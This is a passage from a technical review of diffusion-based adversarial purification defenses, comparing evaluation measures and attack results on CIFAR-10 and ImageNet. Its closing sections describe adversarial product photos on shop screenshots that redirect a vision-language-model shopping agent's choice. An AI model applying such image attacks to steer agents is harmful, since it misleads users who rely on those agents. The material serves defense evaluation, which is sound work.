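The robust accuracies of 45 to 53% come from tests that purify each finished adversarial image once. But DiffPure is random, so the same image can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Several groups have tested DiffPure by purifying each image many times, and the results depend heavily on how each group counts errors. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of attack left DiffPure with 17% robust accuracy by one measure and 39% by another.

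### What a single purification leaves out

Suppose DiffPure mislabels an attacked image in 10% of purifications. A test that purifies the image once will probably count it as robust. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one error, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is 0.65. But if the defender purifies the image ten times and takes the most frequent label, the chance of an error is below 0.2%.

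Averaged over several hundred images, single purifications give an unbiased estimate of how often an attacker succeeds on the first try. Kassis and colleagues call the single-purification test statistically invalid because one run can't reveal how often an image fails. That is true for any one image, but the criticism is too harsh for a whole test set. However, the average doesn't show how the errors are spread across images. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean that half the images always fail or that every image fails half the time. Half the images would survive ten tries in the first case, but only about one in a thousand would in the second.

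### Worst-of-N and majority vote

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, proposed counting an image as robust only if it gets the right label in every one of N purifications. (They are not the group behind GDMP.) For S test images, this worst-of-N robustness is

1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if purification i of image j leads to a wrong label and 0 otherwise. The measure describes systems that let an attacker try again and need to fail only once, such as a login. Wang and colleagues give the example of laboratories where face recognition controls access and users get up to five attempts.

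They also prove that N should be at least M, the number of submissions the system allows. If an image fails with probability p each time, it survives M submissions with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. No unbiased estimate of this probability exists when N is smaller than M, because the average of anything computed from N pass-or-fail results is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. Extrapolating from fewer runs tends to make the defense look too good. With a 10% failure rate, purifying each image once would give an estimate of 90% survival, but the true rate over ten submissions is 35%.

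Kassis and colleagues point out that some systems have no limit on attempts. A spammer can send the same image to a filter as often as necessary. They propose a different remedy, which is to change the defense so that it purifies each image K times and returns the most frequent label:

label = mode{ f(g₁(x)), …, f(g_K(x)) }

Here g₁ to g_K are K random runs of the purifier. Majority-vote robustness is the share of attacked images for which the most common label across these runs is correct. The vote resembles randomized smoothing but uses far fewer copies and gives no guarantee. Voting can raise or lower accuracy. If an image fails in 60% of purifications, always with the same wrong label, one purification is right 40% of the time, but a vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

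Voting suits systems that have time to purify each image several times, and the time needed grows more slowly than the number of copies. On an A100 graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues purified one copy of a CIFAR-10 image in 5.3 seconds, ten copies at once in 6.5 seconds and 128 copies in 26.5 seconds. On ImageNet, one copy took about 7 seconds and eight took about 25. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on the large images that AI agents work with, uses the vote as one of its scoring rules.

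### Results on CIFAR-10

Along with the new measure, Wang and colleagues introduced an attack, also called DiffHammer. Ordinary EOT averages the gradients of all the purifications it samples. Wang and colleagues argue that this works badly when different purifications need different perturbations, because the gradients then partly cancel. For example, an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a cat for a dog may find it easier to aim for one breed than for all breeds at once.

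DiffHammer therefore looks for the largest group of purifications that a single perturbation could fool. At each step it purifies the image ten times and estimates a weight qᵢ for each run, which is high if a change that raises the loss on many purified images would also raise it on this one. It then computes

Jᵀ · (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ ∇Lᵢ

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss at the i-th purified image and J is the derivative of one representative purification. The attack thus backpropagates through one purification instead of ten. Using all ten took about ten times as long and lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 points.

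Wang and colleagues ran DiffHammer on 512 images for up to 150 steps, against a version of DiffPure with 20 denoising steps instead of 100. This version's worst-of-ten robustness was 22.66% under DiffHammer and 31.05% under PGD. Kassis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on 256 images for up to 100 steps, with exact gradients and the full number of denoising steps, and got 17.19%. All the tests use the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows how the result depends on the measure.

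| Measure | Tested by | Classifier | Clean images, same rule (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten purifications | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.98 | 42.54 |
| Worst of ten | Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 76.56 | 22.66 |
| Worst of ten | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | not reported | 17.19 |
| Worst of 20, finished image only | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | not reported | 30.86 |
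| Majority of ten | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.02 | 39.45 |
| Majority of 128 | Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19 | 47.72 |

Even without an attack, DiffPure mislabels nearly a quarter of the images at least once in ten purifications. A worst-of-ten result under attack should therefore be compared with the clean worst-of-ten accuracy of 76.56%, not the usual 90%. Kassis and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 89.06% next to their worst-of-ten result of 17.19%, but the clean figure comes from one purification per image. Counting the worst of ten lowers clean accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, Wang and colleagues measured 53.18% average accuracy on clean images and 26.52% for the worst of ten.

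The errors are also spread very unevenly across images. If every attacked image had the same 42.54% chance of the right label, almost none would survive ten purifications, yet 22.66% did. Kassis and colleagues found a similar result when they used 128 purifications per attack step instead of ten: 17.58% of images survived. For DiffPure, worst-of-N robustness had stopped falling by N = 10, although they write that it keeps falling as N grows. About one image in six seems to resist this attack regardless of the number of attempts.

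The two groups disagree about whether DiffHammer's weighting helps. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt the attack with exact gradients and found 38.28% majority-vote robustness, compared with 39.45% for plain AutoAttack, a difference of three images. They conclude that accurate gradients make the weighting unnecessary. By the worst-of-ten measure, however, robustness was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under AutoAttack. That difference is 18 images out of 256, more than one would expect from chance, although Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation. An advantage by this measure would make sense, because an attack that concentrates on some of the purifications needs only one of them to fail. Against GDMP, DiffHammer had no such advantage over AutoAttack, and by majority vote it did clearly worse.

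Worst-of-N also makes weak attacks look strong. BPDA reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 32.81% by the worst-of-ten measure but only to 72.27% by majority vote. Most of the worst-of-ten successes were occasional errors on images that DiffPure usually labeled correctly.

### Errors that happen by chance

"Worst of ten" understates how many chances the attacker gets in these tests. Kassis and colleagues purify ten copies at every attack step and stop at the first wrong label, so an image passes only if it is labeled correctly after every one of up to 1,000 purifications. Wang and colleagues also test at every step and keep the lowest result. An image that DiffPure mislabels 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten purifications and is almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000.

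In practice, an attacker would run those steps on a private copy of the defense. An error there doesn't carry over to the real system, which draws new random numbers, so 17.19% is probably too low an estimate of robust accuracy against ten submissions. In the single-purification tests, by contrast, robust accuracy is an upper bound apart from sampling error.

The vote of ten has a milder form of the same problem. If an image fails in 30% of purifications, each vote has about a 5% chance of six or more wrong labels. Over 100 steps the attacker will almost certainly see one such vote and stop, although a fresh vote would usually be right. With 128 purifications per vote, such a chance failure is very unlikely, which may explain part of the rise from 39.45% to 47.72%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the rise to the vote itself and note that it came even though they had strengthened the attack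 by averaging the gradients over 128 runs.

Liu and colleagues had avoided the problem by purifying only the final attacked image, 20 times, and counting it as broken if any of the 20 labels was wrong. This is close to what an attacker with 20 submissions would face. They measured 56.25% robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with their own gradient code, 20 attack steps and ten EOT runs, and got 30.86%. They consider the protocol too lenient because it ignores the earlier attack steps, but ignoring those steps seems to make it better for estimating the risk of resubmission.

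Their figures for the larger classifier under this protocol are less certain. They report 35.16% for DiffPure and 8.59% for GDMP, the same two numbers they report for their test with one purification per attack step. Both purifiers are unlikely to have scored exactly the same in both tests, so one pair may be a copying error.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also scores images separately from the attack. It purified DiffAttack's finished images again and found substantially higher robust accuracy than was recorded during the attack. That casts some doubt on DiffAttack's published results, though not on the other re-evaluations, which used different attacks.

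A small test from August 2025 shows that two measures of accuracy under the same attack can differ by about a factor of two. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked Lee and Kim's purifier, cut to nine diffusion steps so that exact gradients fit in memory. They ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT on 64 ImageNet images that the system had classified correctly, using a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, but only nine of the 64 images (14.1%) were classified correctly at every step.

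With so few images, the 14.1% has a standard error of more than four points. It was also measured on a weakened method related to DiffPure, under an unusually large budget, so it is weak evidence about DiffPure itself. The sample was small because such tests take a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues needed two A100 processors for two days, or one processor-day for every 16 images.

### Results on ImageNet

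Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure on ImageNet with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They purified eight copies at each step, the most that fit in the processor's memory, and averaged each gradient over 16 runs.

| Classifier | Clean, one purification (%) | Attacked, worst of eight (%) | Clean, majority of eight (%) | Attacked, majority of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 74.22 | 12.11 | 77.02 | 29.69 |
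| DeiT-S | 73.63 | 21.09 | 77.34 | 32.81 |

Voting raises clean accuracy by about three points and more than doubles the robustness of WideResNet-50-2, but the defense still loses well over half its accuracy under attack. As on CIFAR-10, stopping at the first bad vote probably somewhat overstates the attack's strength. A larger vote might help, but at this resolution it would have to run in several batches.

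On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, Wang and colleagues found that DiffHammer lowered average accuracy to 38.36% and worst-of-ten robustness to 31.25%. The two measures are much closer together than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the tests used a t* of 0.05, a third of DiffPure's usual value for ImageNet, and a lower t* makes the purifier less random.

### A perceptual limit instead of a pixel limit

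In another test, Kassis and colleagues replaced the limit on pixel changes with a limit on visible difference. They measured this difference with LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network and compares the features the network extracts. Identical images have an LPIPS distance of 0, and the attacker could alter an image up to a distance of 0.05.

Majority voting did not help. On CIFAR-10, with 128 votes, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, with eight votes, it kept 0.00% with all three classifiers. On clean images, the same systems were 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 73 to 77% accurate on ImageNet.

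This threat model differs from the one behind DiffPure's main results. Any color value may change by more than the ℓ∞ budget allows, as long as the two pictures are similar under LPIPS. The near-zero accuracies therefore don't mean that DiffPure's robustness under the ℓ∞ limit is also near zero. But they are relevant to Nie and colleagues' broader claim that purification defends against unfamiliar attacks, which they had tested using StAdv, an attack that also doesn't limit how much each pixel can change.

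The result is less serious if people would notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took their threshold of 0.05 from earlier work on image watermarks and image matching, where it had kept changes unobtrusive, but they did not run a viewer study. The threshold may be less reliable for 32-by-32-pixel pictures. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept only 0.78% accuracy in the same kind of test, so the weakness isn't limited to ordinary classifiers.

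### Whether purification is still viable

Kassis and colleagues conclude that current diffusion-based purification is "not a viable response" to adversarial examples. The worst-of-N results are the weakest support for that conclusion, because scoring each image by the worst of N runs lowers the measured accuracy of any random defense, even on clean images, but doesn't affect a deterministic classifier.

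Whether the penalty is unfair depends on the system. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness makes a deployed defense less secure than a deterministic one, and that defenses against white-box attackers should avoid it where possible. For a login or a spam filter, the extra failures are real. Wang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own, but only about 35% in the worst of ten with DiffPure in front of it.

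Lucas and colleagues also hold that a truly robust defense stays effective when made deterministic. DiffPure does badly by that standard, since similar purifiers lose much of their robustness once the attacker knows their random numbers. Fixing the random numbers can therefore solve the resubmission problem only if they stay secret.

Majority voting is the better solution and recovers a good part of the lost accuracy. With 128 votes, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 47.72%, about the same as with a single purification in the re-evaluations, but resubmitting an image now seldom changes the outcome. Wang and colleagues object that voting takes time and makes a random defense behave more like a deterministic one, which may lose some of the benefit of randomness. The measured times show that the delay is minor for small images. The larger problem is that the best adversarially trained classifiers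 keep about 70% robust accuracy under the same budget without any purification.

All these attacks also assume white-box access, including access to the diffusion model's weights, and many hours of computation. On ImageNet, 100 steps with 16 runs each would take about four hours per image at the speeds Kassis and colleagues report. An attacker with one valuable target could easily spend that long. Access to the weights is a stronger assumption, and attackers who don't know about the purifier achieve very little. But DiffPure's diffusion models are public, and Kang and colleagues' attack also worked well on classifiers they hadn't used to make the images.

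Kassis and colleagues still call purification promising, and they suggest keeping part of the random process private in future versions. The strength of such a defense would depend on how well an attacker could imitate the private part, for instance by training a diffusion model on similar photographs.

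## Modified versions tested against the original

Several groups have tried to make DiffPure more robust by changing one part of it. When they test both versions with the same attack, the difference in robustness shows how much that part limited the original. On CIFAR-10, the best-supported gain is about five points. Some groups claim much larger gains, but they used weaker attacks.

### Training on attacked images

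Li and colleagues built the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM) to test how much it matters that DiffPure's diffusion model was never trained on adversarial images. ADBM purifies images as DiffPure does, but the researchers first fine-tune the network to turn noised adversarial images back into the clean originals.

In ADBM, the training image x contains c(t) times an adversarial perturbation εₐ as well as the usual noise ε, and the network learns to treat that perturbation as part of the noise. Training minimizes the average of

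‖ ε + c(t) εₐ / √(1 − α(t)) − n(x, t) ‖², where c(t) = α(t*) (1 − α(t)) / ( √α(t) (1 − α(t*)) )

and n(x, t) is the network's output. At t = t*, c(t) equals √α(t*), so x is exactly the noised adversarial image that the purifier starts from. At t = 0, c(t) is zero and only the clean image remains. The perturbation fades faster than the noise. With t* = 0.1, about a quarter of it is left at t = 0.05, compared with about half of the noise.

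Li and colleagues create the perturbations by attacking a classifier through the diffusion network. At each training step, they pick one time and one noise sample, then take three PGD steps to find a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the network's estimate of the clean image. They keep the time and noise fixed during these steps, so they don't need EOT. The classifier doesn't change. Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

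They then attacked ADBM, DiffPure and three earlier modifications on CIFAR-10, using 200 PGD steps, exact gradients and 20 EOT runs. DiffPure and ADBM both removed the noise in five DDIM steps. The budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Purifier | Clean images (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) | Average under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
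| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| DiffPure with Langevin sampling | 92.2 | 43.8 | 55.5 | 39.8 | 46.4 |
| GDMP with guidance | 93.2 | 22.1 | 35.7 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| ScoreOpt | 91.4 | 13.3 | 28.9 | 10.9 | 17.7 |

ADBM beat DiffPure by 4.4 points on average and lost only 0.6 points on clean images. It also did better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although all its training perturbations were ℓ∞. Training only on clean images therefore hurts DiffPure but explains only a small part of the weakness, since the ℓ∞ attack still lowers ADBM's accuracy by 44 points. A higher timestep gave DiffPure a similar gain under ℓ∞ attacks but reduced clean accuracy more.

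Average robust accuracy was only about 50%, one point above DiffPure, when Li and colleagues created the perturbations for the training images without the classifier, or let the time or noise vary during the PGD steps. ADBM evidently has to train against a good attack. That makes it a kind of adversarial training for the purifier, which loses DiffPure's advantage of not having to choose an attack in advance. ADBM still works with different classifiers. A network fine-tuned with one classifier protected two others about as well as networks fine-tuned for them.

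None of the three earlier modifications beat DiffPure on average. Langevin sampling helped slightly under ℓ∞ attacks but made results worse under the other two attack types. GDMP did much worse than DiffPure, as did ScoreOpt, which optimizes the image instead of denoising it step by step.

### A separate noise level for each image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* changes only the timestep. Its method, SSNI, is based on the observation that some images need more noise than others. SSNI estimates the right amount from the size of the score, which tends to be larger for images unlike the clean training data. On CIFAR-10, the score also grew with the size of the perturbation. The main version sets

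t(x) = (t* + b) / ( 1 + exp( −(‖S(x)‖ − μ)/τ ) )

Here S(x) is the score averaged over low noise levels, up to step 20 of 1,000, and μ is the mean of ‖S(x)‖ over a set of clean images. The constant τ controls how sharply the noise level changes, and b allows suspicious images to get more noise than t*. An average clean image gets half of t* + b.

The table shows DiffPure's accuracy without and with SSNI under ℓ∞ attacks at the usual budgets.

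| Dataset and classifier | Clean, DiffPure (%) | Clean, with SSNI (%) | Robust, DiffPure (%) | Robust, with SSNI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.71 | 93.29 | 47.98 | 48.63 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 90.89 | 94.47 | 52.15 | 52.47 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.23 | 70.25 | 30.34 | 33.66 |

SSNI's gain on CIFAR-10 is almost entirely in clean accuracy, as the robust accuracies differ by no more than the spread between runs. DiffPure's usual timestep is apparently higher than necessary for many clean images. The robust gain on ImageNet is larger, but the attack there used only 20 PGD steps. All these attacks used 20 EOT runs and gradients from a surrogate process, with at most ten denoising steps on ImageNet, so exact gradients might lower the robust accuracies. SSNI makes purifying an ImageNet image about 60% slower.

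A stricter test compares SSNI with a fixed noise level that has the same clean accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* ran this test in November 2026 on pictures of web-shop pages from which an AI agent had to choose a product. The attacker could visibly alter one product photo but didn't know about the purifier. The agent chose correctly on 56.7% of attacked pages with SSNI and on 75.0% with the fixed level. On a separate set of pages, the fixed level did better by 17.9 points.

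The score was a poor guide to these attacks. Smooth changes to a product photo raised SSNI's estimated noise level by only about 1%, probably because they looked like ordinary image content. An attack can therefore be strong without leading SSNI to add much more noise. This outside test doesn't contradict the gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the images and perturbations were very different.

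### More noise and a pull toward the input

The method in *NADD*, from January 2026, adds much more noise than DiffPure, both at the start and during denoising. This much noise would normally let the diffusion model replace the picture with a different one. To prevent that, NADD pulls the image toward a target during denoising:

target = xₐ + r · v/‖v‖

Here xₐ is the input, v is a random direction and r is a random distance between a lower and an upper limit. The target therefore lies in a ring around the input. In NADD, this target is meant to keep the purified image close enough to the input to preserve its content but not so close that it recovers the attack. The pull gets weaker as the noise decreases and stops before the end.

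But the ring leaves the perturbation in the target. The random offsets average to zero, so the average target is the attacked image. More likely, the perturbation stays out because the pull weakens and ends early. A theorem gives limits for both edges of the ring, but the one for the inner edge is very weak. It guarantees that the image stays outside that edge with a probability of at least 1/(2√(2π) N) for N steps, which is 0.7% for the 29 steps used on ImageNet.

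NADD kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, 2.07 points above the best earlier result its creators cite. NADD takes so few steps that they could use exact gradients, and they averaged each one over 20 runs. But they copied DiffPure's results from earlier papers instead of running the same attack on it. NADD also uses a newer diffusion model, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the extra noise, the pull or the better model made the difference.

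AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, and it is also a poor choice for testing NADD because NADD adds even more randomness. The PGD tests on ImageNet may not make up for this, since they used only 20 steps.

NADD's improvement in speed is clearer. On an H100 graphics processor, it purified an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 seconds for a 100-step DiffPure. Its advertised 47-fold speedup is relative to Lee and Kim's purifier, which processes each image eight times.

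### Optimization instead of sampling

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, replaced the reverse process with an optimization that improves the input over several rounds. In each round, TARO makes two noisy copies of the current image and denoises each with one run of the network. The copy with more noise gives a coarse estimate u_c, which should contain less of the attack. The copy with less noise gives a more detailed estimate u_f. TARO then moves the current image toward

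u_c + γ (u_f − u_c)

If γ is greater than 1, the target lies beyond the detailed estimate and exaggerates its differences from the coarse one. Setting γ to 1.5 worked best against ℓ∞ attacks. A variant, TARO-AA, adds a second network trained on adversarial perturbations.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10. The first two tests use the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the third uses Kassis and colleagues' perceptual limit.

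| Attack | DiffPure (%) | TARO (%) | TARO-AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, gradient through one step | 51.3 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| AutoAttack, gradient through all steps | – | 71.1 | 87.5 |
| Perceptual attack | 0.0 | – | 90.1 |

TARO's 37-point lead over DiffPure in the first row comes from an attack that doesn't differentiate through the whole optimization. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves explain why this matters. Suppose a purifier updates its image z by z − η∇L(z), where L is the loss it minimizes. The derivative of this update is

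I − η∇²L(z)

Standard software treats ∇L(z) as a constant unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so the second term disappears. The attacker's gradient then omits how a change to the input would affect later updates. Wesego and Rooshenas found this fault in tests of CLIPure, a purifier that optimizes an image's representation in the vision-language model CLIP. Restoring the missing term lowered the robust accuracy of CLIPure's two versions from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to zero.

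When the attack on TARO included every step, its robust accuracy fell from 88.3% to 71.1%. Three groups had measured 62 to 64% for DiffPure under AutoAttack, so TARO's advantage may be less than ten points. This estimate is uncertain because the TARO test used only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points. PGD with the same gradients would probably lower TARO's accuracy further, as it did for DiffPure.

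TARO's ℓ2 results also suggest that the ℓ∞ attack was too weak. The basic version kept only 69.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, whereas DiffPure does much better under this budget than under ℓ∞ attacks. An evenly spread ℓ2 perturbation changes each color value only slightly, so many of the successful ℓ2 perturbations may also fit within the ℓ∞ budget, even though the ℓ∞ attack did not find them.

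TARO can also interfere with attacks because it treats the target as a constant when updating the image in each round. If an attack does the same when computing its gradient, the gradient omits the diffusion network's response to the input, even when computed through every round. Removing this feature lowered robust accuracy by only one to two points, but that test again used the one-step gradient.

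In the perceptual test, Wesego and Rooshenas attacked a version of DiffPure that uses a newer diffusion model and reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, which independently confirms the weakness Kassis and colleagues had found. Wesego and Rooshenas also report 90.1% accuracy for TARO-AA under attack, but this result is much less convincing. TARO-AA is only about 93% accurate on clean images, so the attack had almost no effect, whereas an adversarially trained classifier had kept less than 1% accuracy under the same kind of attack. They used 100 steps and 20 EOT runs on 64 images, but they don't specify whether the gradient passes through the whole optimization. It is therefore more likely that the attack failed than that TARO-AA is so much more robust.

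Results for ScoreOpt, the older optimization method, also call for caution. Wesego and Rooshenas list its two versions at 68.9% and 70.2% with WideResNet-70-16. Li and colleagues used exact gradients and measured 13.3% with the same classifier architecture and ℓ∞ budget. The defense's settings may have differed too, but a gap of more than 50 points shows how much an incomplete attack can overstate robustness.

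The tables in *TARO* also list ADBM at 70.5% under BPDA, compared with 81.4% for DiffPure. The DiffPure figure comes from the original 100-step version, so the comparison is not a fair test of ADBM's gain.

### Screenshots read by AI agents

The web-shop tests in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* also covered attackers who know about the purifier. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, reads a screenshot with five products and chooses one. A seller could alter a product photo to make the agent choose that product. In the tests, the attacker could change each color value in the photo by up to 64/255, enough for people to see. Without a defense, such changes redirected the agent on 43 of 60 pages.

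Diffusion purifiers usually shrink or enlarge an image to the size their model was trained on, which is a serious problem for images with small text. When an agent had to answer questions about text in photographs, shrinking the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels for one purifier lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying them in overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by only 4.0 points, so the researchers also used tiles for the web-shop pages.

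The defense closest to DiffPure adds noise up to a fixed level of 0.2, on the same scale as t*, and removes it in two DDIM steps. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise in the areas that the agent's vision network responds to most. The table compares them with two simple defenses, JPEG compression and adding noise without removing it.

| Defense | Accuracy if the attacker doesn't know the defense (%) | Accuracy if the attacker knows it (%) |
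|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC with more noise outside those areas | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Noise without denoising | 39.6 | 12.1 |

The DiffPure-style purifier's accuracy fell by 34 points, to 50.8%, when the attacker knew about the defense. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for that accuracy runs from 38% to 63%, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Purification still did far better than the simple defenses.

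The attack used exact gradients through every tile and denoising step. It averaged over only two noise samples per step, but using eight made no difference for the fixed-level purifier. Rescoring the finished images with 32 new samples changed the results for the three diffusion purifiers by at most 2.6 points, so these results don't depend on a few chance errors.

However, the attack needed more steps. On 20 pages, extending it from 60 to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy from 95% to 80%, so the 50.8% in the table is probably too high. The same changes lowered DC's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

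DC's extra noise in selected areas seems to contribute little. Without it, accuracy against attackers who didn't know the defense fell by 3.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Adding more noise to the rest of the page raised accuracy against informed attackers from 57.5% to 80.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by about two more points. The improvement is consistent with the CIFAR-10 finding that stronger attacks need a higher timestep. However, the researchers didn't repeat the longer attack on this version, so its true accuracy may be lower.
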